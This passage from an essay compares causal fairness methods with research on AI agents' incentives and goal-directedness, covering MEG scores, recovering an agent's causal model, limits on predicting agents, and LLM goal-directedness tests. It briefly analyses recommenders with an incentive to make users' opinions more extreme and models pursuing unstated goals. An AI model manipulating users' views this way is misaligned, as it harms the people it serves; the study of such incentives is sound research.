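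A score also applies only to the conditions in which the agent was observed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the grid. A goal may predict behaviour well until conditions change. For example, a mouse that follows anything yellow will seem to want cheese until the maze also contains a lemon. The researchers suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions might separate real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

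### Recovering a causal model from choices

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the world as well as its goals. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They also prove that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

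Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It believes that the chance of rain is 0.8, but we don't know this. We tell it that a machine will force the weather to be dry with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of rain is then 0.8(1 − m), so the agent stops betting on rain when m passes 0.375. We can observe that switch and calculate the agent's original belief as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If we repeat this after telling the agent that the machine has also removed all the clouds, and the implied chance of rain changes, the agent must believe that clouds affect rain.

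The general proof also looks for the points at which the best choice changes. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect any of the environmental variables that its utility depends on. (Betting on rain doesn't change the weather.)
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The model includes all common causes of its variables, although the agent needn't observe them.
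- The agent knows how the environment has changed, and chooses optimally after every "local" change and every random mixture of such changes. A local change replaces a variable's value according to a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it or reversing yes and no.

Under these assumptions, an observer can use the agent's choices to infer the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. This fails only in rare coincidences, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

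If the agent is not optimal but never loses more than δ of expected utility, the observer can recover an approximate model. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

This is a strong result, but the observer needs much more than a record of the agent's ordinary behaviour. The agent has to respond to every possible local change, including changes to things nobody knows how to alter, and the observer must already know the agent's goal. MEG can look for a goal when the researcher can run policies in the environment, and this theorem recovers beliefs about the environment from a known goal, but neither method finds the goal and the beliefs at once.

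Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to decisions that do change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals. It also proves that an optimal agent that cares only about the immediate outcome doesn't need to learn how its actions change the environment.

Richens and Everitt suggest that a recovered model could supply the causal knowledge that fairness methods need. This seems too optimistic for counterfactual fairness. The model recovered using the theorem consists of a graph and probabilities. These predict the results of experiments, but as with Bob's income, they don't determine what would have happened to a particular person.

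### Predicting an agent in a new environment

More often, an observer has seen an agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much the observer can conclude. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model and is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer also sees those effects, including the utility.

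An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its options in a new environment, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. Among the patients it has seen, treatment 1 works for 60 percent and treatment 0 for 40 percent. Now the AI must treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a particular level. Which treatment will it choose?

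In the original data, 40 percent of patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half of them. The data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond after their blood pressure changed. With the drug, treatment 1 could therefore work for anywhere between 40 and 100 percent of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20 and 80 percent. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the original data perfectly and lead to opposite choices:

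| Patients | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

In a case like this, the observer can rule out a treatment if and only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. The bounds on fairness rest on a similar comparison. Suppose 80 percent of the original patients already had the blood pressure in question, and the treatments worked equally well for them. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 80 percent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for at most 60 percent, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

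Watching the agent in more environments narrows the ranges, and knowing part of the causal graph can too. However, if the agent knows only that some variables now behave differently, and nobody knows how, the observer can't rule anything out.

The observer also needs to know something about the agent's goal. In the original example, the AI might believe that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.4. If the AI is instead pursuing a proxy for the patient's health, and the proxy is good at least 90 percent of the time when health is good, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that the difference is no more than 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the limit is 1, the same as with no data.

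An observer cannot determine some of an agent's beliefs, however much of its behaviour they see in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues define a fairness gap as the change the agent would expect in a person's utility if their protected attribute had been different. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the possible values of the gap always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. If the average utility in a group is 0.6, for example, the gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. Behaviour in that environment therefore cannot show either that the agent believes its decisions are unfair or that it believes they are even roughly fair.

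They also derive limits on how much harm the AI believes it causes, but the printed formula appears to contain a mistake. If two treatments both always work, choosing one over the other can't harm anyone, yet the formula gives a harm of at least 1. The usual bounds for this kind of question imply that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harmed between 0 and 40 percent of the original patients.

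These limits are consistent with the theorem about recovering an agent's causal model, which Richens and Everitt also worked on. That theorem assumes that the observer has seen the agent respond to every local change, whereas an observer who has seen only one environment can infer only ranges.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model rather than a property of the system itself.

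They begin with some awkward cases for MEG. If a maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good at finding it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again as good as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive in the first case, and that the result in the second depends on how one models the situation.

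The formula handles both cases better than this suggests. If all policies earn the same utility, the only model policy is the random one, so every mouse scores zero. This holds for the black hole whether or not the diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its fate. The first case is still a problem, because a mouse searching an empty maze for cheese has a goal but scores zero. However, MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none, and the mouse's score could rise if someone put cheese in the maze.

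In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice choose at the same time, each after observing the other's choice. This produces a cycle in the graph, but mainly because the description is impossible, since neither mouse can wait for the other. If each sees the other's previous move instead, the cycle disappears. A researcher could also score one mouse at a time and treat the other's habits as part of the environment, though this would miss some strategies, such as bluffing. A full analysis of both mice may take too long to compute, but that wouldn't make it subjective.

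Their argument about the level of detail is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can test some of these possibilities, for example by offering it bread. But there are always more distinctions than anyone has tested, and two goals that lead to the same action in every observed situation fit the mouse's observed behaviour equally well.

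Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. One paper they criticise is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). The paper counts a policy as goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions (those that give a reward in only a few situations). They say Xu and Rivera train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity.

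Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for this, because the classifiers were given only the raw weights and not what the networks computed from an input. Networks with very different weights can perform the same calculation.

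Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on choices the observer makes. Orseau and colleagues' triangle was classified as a device, then as an agent once the observer allowed for changes of goal, and MEG depends on the variables in the diagram. Yet two people who make the same choices will get the same MEG score, and they can check whether it predicts what the system does next. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions clearly. Researchers could check whether different tests rank systems in the same order, which would be surprising if the results reflected only the observers' choices.

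### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on this. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone has given it:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. This score separates effort from ability, which MEG does not do, since a clumsy agent and a lazy one can behave identically.

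The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing it on parts of the task separately. In the height test, models could measure a block as often as they liked, with an error of about 10 percent each time. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when they also had to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to try hard improved its results only somewhat.

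The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar on two other tests, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models. One test counted how many measurements a model took when that was its only job, and the other recorded whether it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This consistency is limited evidence that the scores don't depend only on the observer's interpretation, because every test involved blocks and the eight models date from early 2025 or before. The study also measured only how hard models pursued the goal in their instructions. A low score could mean that a model had little drive, or that it was also pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short.

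In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could be distracted from its assigned goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

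The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, with a useless key on one of two equally short routes, it collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Three explanations predict much the same moves: the model may have a weak desire for keys, it may have picked up a habit from training data in which keys are usually worth having, or it may have wrongly believed that it would need this one.

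Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They trained classifiers to decode where the model represented its own position and the goal's, and recovered a rough map of the grid. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. With such a map, a researcher can sometimes tell whether a model that moved away from the goal had stopped pursuing it or was mistaken about the goal's position.

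## Did the two fields share methods or develop them separately?

The two fields share their foundations, and incentive researchers took the concept of counterfactual fairness directly from fairness research. But the two fields seem to have developed their methods for dealing with an unknown graph mostly separately. Four of the main incentive papers cite none of the fairness research on rival models, hidden confounding or partly known graphs, and several methods that look alike serve different purposes. Worst-case bounds are the main exception.

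### Who cites whom

| Incentive paper | References | On algorithmic fairness | On fairness when the graph is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | 70 | 9 | 0 |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2022 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| MacDermott and colleagues, 2024 | 41 | 1 | 0 |

The nearest thing to an exception is a 2017 paper by Bonchi and colleagues, which extracts a causal network from records of past decisions. The 2019 incentive paper cites it only as one of several works that use causal graphs to study discrimination.

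Incentive researchers often cited fairness researchers who had studied uncertainty over the causal graph, but not their papers on that subject. The 2021 paper cites *Counterfactual Fairness*, whose four authors also wrote the 2017 paper on rival models. It also cites a 2017 paper by Kilbertus, who later led the work on sensitivity analysis, and one by Zhang, Wu and Wu, who later derived bounds on counterfactual fairness. All of these researchers' work on unknown graphs was available by 2021.

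MacDermott and colleagues cite Kusner and colleagues once, in a list of a dozen works that apply causal models to ethics and safety. Chris Russell, the lead author of the rival-models paper, co-wrote another paper on that list, about explaining automated decisions.

Kenton and colleagues say that their method should make analyses of safety and fairness more reliable, and name seven papers that would benefit, only one of which is about fairness. The method would also help with fairness less than this suggests, because the analyst usually knows that the prediction is the decision and is unsure about the arrows between facts about people. To find these arrows, the algorithm would need experiments that assign people a race or a school.

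These counts cover only one direction of influence. Fairness research on unknown graphs also has traceable sources of its own. Valério and colleagues take their fairness criterion from Kusner and colleagues, their way of counting changed decisions from Carreiro and colleagues, and their discovery algorithm from the Tetrad software project. Silva and Álvarez both discuss the rival-models paper. None of these links depended on incentive research.

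### Shared people and shared sources

Researchers from the two fields have worked together. Silvia Chiappa, who developed a version of counterfactual fairness that treats some causal paths as fair and others as unfair, gave feedback on both the 2019 and the 2021 incentive papers. Carolyn Ashurst gave feedback on the 2021 paper. In 2022, Ashurst, Carey, Chiappa and Everitt published a paper on how a predictor can be unfair even when the labels it learns from are fair. This is the one fairness paper that Kenton and colleagues cite. It brings incentive analysis into fairness research by giving conditions that an analyst can check on a causal graph, but it assumes that the analyst already has the graph.

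Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper, co-written by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, on recommenders that tamper with their users' preferences. Kasirzadeh has separately criticised the use of counterfactuals about social categories such as race. That criticism concerns whether such counterfactuals make sense, which is a different problem from uncertainty over the causal graph.

Elias Bareinboim's work also appears in both fields. He co-wrote the 2025 paper that bounds the unfairness of COMPAS scores, and incentive researchers cite several of his earlier results. Everitt and colleagues also found one of these results, proving in 2021 that a graphical test for which facts are worth knowing before a decision could not be improved. They note that, after their preprint appeared, two papers co-written by Bareinboim independently reached the same result.

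Most of what the fields share comes from older work on causality. Both use Judea Pearl's structural causal models and his treatment of interventions and counterfactuals. Both also draw on Christopher Meek's 1995 work. Fairness researchers use his rules for orienting arrows. Everitt and colleagues cite his proof that nearly all probability distributions show the dependences that their graph permits, and they suggest that a similar result probably holds for incentives.

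The statistician Philip Dawid influenced incentive research more directly. In 2002, he gave each variable in a causal graph a parameter variable that determines its distribution. He acknowledged that these parameters could be linked but did not study the links. Kenton and colleagues add these links and use them to identify agents.

Some influence diagrams for counterfactual questions require every variable downstream of a decision to be fully determined by that variable's direct causes. Everitt and colleagues report Dawid's objection that a modeller may know nothing about these deterministic relationships, even though they can change the answer. Dawid thought a suitable probabilistic model could answer such questions more accurately. His objection resembles the difficulty with Bob's income and Silva's correlation ρ. So incentive researchers had met the problem by 2019, but through Dawid's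 work on influence diagrams rather than through fairness research.

### Where incentive research uses fairness directly

The strongest mathematical link is a theorem in the 2021 paper. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attend, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades.

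Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. They prove that if a sensitive attribute has a response incentive, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to that attribute, and that otherwise at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair.

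To check for a response incentive, an analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that carry no useful information. If a path of arrows from A to the decision remains, a response incentive is possible. In the example, the arrow from gender is deleted, but the path from race through high school remains. Kusner and colleagues' test would flag both attributes, because a predictor could use either. The new test shows that training rewards unfairness by race only. If the university stops using high school as an input, the incentive involving race disappears too.

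Both tests rely on the fact that if no path of arrows leads from A to the decision, changing A can't change the decision, whatever the equations are. The test for instrumental control incentives applies the same reasoning to paths from the decision through a variable to the utility.

The theorem also depends on equations that no data can test. Suppose a school uses a coin toss to assign each pupil to a good or a bad teacher, and the university sees which teacher an applicant had. In one model, heads means the good teacher for everyone. In another, heads means the good teacher for one group and the bad teacher for the other. Half of each group gets the good teacher in both models, so no data on groups and teachers can distinguish the models. But in the second model, every applicant would have had the other teacher if they had belonged to the other group, so any predictor that uses the teacher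 is counterfactually unfair.

Experiments don't remove this difficulty. The basic discovery procedure of Kenton and colleagues draws an arrow only if changing one variable changes the distribution of another. In the second model, it would therefore draw no arrow from group to teacher, although the teacher each pupil gets depends on their group. Yet Kenton and colleagues state that the procedure always returns the correct causal graph, even for models without mechanism variables.

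### Matching the methods

| Approach | Fairness research | Incentive research | Same mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Finds a predictor that is roughly fair in every model | Finds the goal that best predicts behaviour | No |
| Worst-case bounds | Finds the range of unfairness that fits the data | Finds the range of beliefs or choices that fits past behaviour | Yes |
| Learned graphs | Infers arrows mainly from observations | Infers arrows from experiments on every variable | Partly |
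| Experiments | Changes one input, such as the name on a job application | Changes how the agent's environment works | No |

Both methods for rival models start with a list of possibilities, but a longer list affects their results differently. Adding a model to Russell and colleagues' list can make an acceptable predictor harder to find but never easier, so a longer list strengthens the fairness guarantee. Adding a goal to MacDermott and colleagues' list can only raise the goal-directedness score or leave it unchanged, so a high score is less impressive when the list is longer.

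In 2019, Everitt and colleagues suggested repeating an incentive analysis for several possible diagrams. This is a closer match, but they cite no source for the idea, and it is simple enough that they could easily have thought of it themselves.

An appendix to the same paper handles uncertainty in another way. If the relationship between two variables is unknown, the modeller adds an unobserved variable Θ that determines it, and gives each value of Θ a probability. The appendix uses the example of an agent that doesn't yet know how its actions change its surroundings. This resembles assigning probabilities to candidate models, except that the agent is uncertain rather than the analyst. For instance, a recommender might assign only a 10 percent probability to opinions affecting clicks. It could still have an incentive to change opinions, because that possibility affects how many clicks it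 expects. The diagram must therefore include an arrow from opinions to clicks, even though opinions probably don't affect clicks.

The two fields solve the same kind of problem when they compute worst-case bounds. Both find the highest and lowest values a quantity can take across the causal models that fit their observations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt apply this method to an agent's beliefs about fairness.

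Graph learning overlaps less, because independence tests usually leave a set of equivalent graphs, while Kenton and colleagues' experiments single out one.

The two kinds of experiment change different things. An experimenter who randomly assigns names to job applications changes what an employer sees about each applicant. To test whether the employer is an agent, the experimenter would have to change what happens after hiring, for example by training one group of employees, and then see whether the employer's hiring rule changed.

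### How much does access explain?

Fairness researchers cannot assign race at random, so they developed bounds and sensitivity analysis. Agent incentive researchers could design experiments instead, because they can retrain a simulated agent in many environments. Kenton and colleagues say that having experimental data "makes the identification question trivial", though fairness researchers have spent years on that question. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that hidden confounders are not a concern for their algorithms in Markov decision processes, because they can run other policies and measure the results.

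But the main division is between machines and people, because researchers can experiment freely only on the machines. A fairness auditor can give a classifier hundreds of counterfactual versions of each person, as Valério and colleagues do, but can't change the people themselves. Researchers who study a recommender can likewise retrain it but can't choose how its users' opinions respond to posts. The mouse-and-cheese example avoids this problem only because it has no people in it. As incentive researchers move to systems that interact with the public, they will probably need more of the methods that fairness researchers already have.

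### Do people break the assumptions?

Kenton and colleagues also question the principle of independent causal mechanisms, a common assumption in causal machine learning. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change any other, and knowing one mechanism reveals nothing about another.

Decision-makers violate both parts of the principle. A landlord might learn that people in a certain job often miss their rent, and stop accepting them as tenants. The landlord's rule then depends on how jobs affect payment, and anyone who knows that effect can guess the rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle applies only if no agents helped to generate the data. They name sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents during training as likely problem cases. Most fairness datasets would be problem cases too, since they record decisions about loans, admissions or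 arrests.

Most of the fairness methods don't use the principle of independent mechanisms, which limits the damage. Valério and colleagues say their discovery algorithm assumes that the data are faithful to the graph, that there are no hidden common causes or selection bias, and that every record comes independently from the same distribution. Zuo and colleagues also rely on independences in the data, as does Chikahara. The principle would matter more to an analyst choosing between equivalent graphs, because some discovery methods use it to decide which of two variables is the cause.

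A counterfactual about one person doesn't require the principle either. If Bob had been an immigrant, the tax authority would have had one different record and no reason to change its rule. Researchers can therefore use rival models, sensitivity analysis and bounds to describe a society of agents, provided that the agents' habits stay the same during data collection. Dependent mechanisms still cause problems in at least three situations.

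The first is pooled data. Suppose that schools in one region add 10 points to every grade, and the local university responds by raising its admission threshold from 60 to 70. If the data also cover a region where nothing changed, a student with a grade of 65 is admitted there but rejected in the first region. Region now affects both grades and the admission rule, so a model that omits it has hidden confounding. If the university hadn't responded, region would have affected admission only through grades, and omitting it would not have confounded the relationship between grades and admission.

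The second is faithfulness. A decision-maker can violate it by making two influences cancel on purpose, although people usually defend it by saying that influences would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Suppose that belonging to a disadvantaged group lowers the test scores of half its members by 20 points and doesn't affect the others' scores. A university gives every member the same bonus, sized to make admission rates equal across groups. Admission now looks unrelated to group membership, even though some members are worse off than they would have been outside the group and others are better off. A discovery algorithm could then mark past admission as a variable that the protected attribute doesn't affect, and Zuo and colleagues' predictor would use it.

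The third is what happens after an organisation starts using a predictor. The fraud model from the tax example is fair if it uses income only through I − 0.2N. If employers then change their behaviour and the effect of nationality on income falls from 0.2 to 0.1, I − 0.2N becomes 0.5 − 0.1N + E. This would be 0.1 higher for Bob if he were an immigrant, so the model is no longer fair. Methods that subtract the influence of A, including Russell and colleagues' and Kilbertus and colleagues', need the size of that influence to stay the same. A predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A needs only that A doesn't start to affect them.

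Advice to rejected applicants is the most likely to become outdated. If thousands of people open savings accounts because a lender told them to, having an account will predict repayment less well. If the lender then retrains its model, it will change the rule the advice was based on.

### Methods that could cross over

Sensitivity analysis would suit the recommender that learns from past clicks. In the earlier example, it chose the provocative feed only if that feed made more than a quarter of moderate users more extreme. That threshold assumed 8 clicks from each user who became more extreme. Suppose the number is k instead, and the feed shifts a share p of moderate users. With 4 clicks from users who stay moderate and 5 on the neutral feed, as before, the recommender chooses the provocative feed if

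4(1 − p) + kp > 5, or p > 1/(k − 4) when k is greater than 4.

At k = 6 the threshold rises to 50 percent, and at k = 5 or below the recommender never prefers the provocative feed. An auditor who doesn't know how easily people change their minds could calculate this threshold and ask experts whether a shift that large is plausible, as Kilbertus and colleagues suggest for hidden confounding.

Zuo and colleagues' tests on partially directed graphs could also help with incentives. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable X only if a directed path runs from its decision through X to its utility. An analyst could rule out the incentive if X is a definite non-descendant of the decision, or if the utility is a definite non-descendant of X. Checking these conditions separately might raise a false alarm, because there may be no single graph consistent with the learned one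 that contains both parts of the path. But if the learned graph is right, the checks would never miss a path.

That proviso is a serious one for recommenders. In the example where provocative posts always make opinions more extreme, we can infer the opinion from the post and the post from the opinion. Clicks are then independent of the post given the opinion, and independent of the opinion given the post. The PC algorithm would therefore remove both links to clicks, leaving clicks unconnected. An analyst who trusted this graph would conclude that the recommender couldn't affect clicks.

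In the other direction, Kenton and colleagues' test for agents could help detect covert discrimination. Everitt and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both base admissions on the applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, while the other wants fewer women and uses department as a stand-in for gender. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, so a causal graph that omits the universities' goals can't distinguish them. The researchers acknowledge that an outsider may not know what a university is trying to achieve.

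An outsider could learn something by watching how each university adapts when applicants' preferences change. Suppose physics and English each have 100 places, with 200 applicants for physics and 400 for English, and most women apply for English. Both universities admit 50 percent of applicants to physics and 25 percent to English. Then most women start applying for physics instead, while the total number of applicants to each department stays the same. The first university has no reason to change its admission rates, but the second would make physics harder to get into.

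This test doesn't require anyone to assign gender at random. MacDermott and colleagues' score would be harder to use here, because it requires running other admission policies to see what they achieve. Preferences sometimes change without an experiment, but funding or the quality of applicants may change in the same years. A university might then make physics harder to enter for a legitimate reason, and the outsider would have to deal with hidden confounding again.
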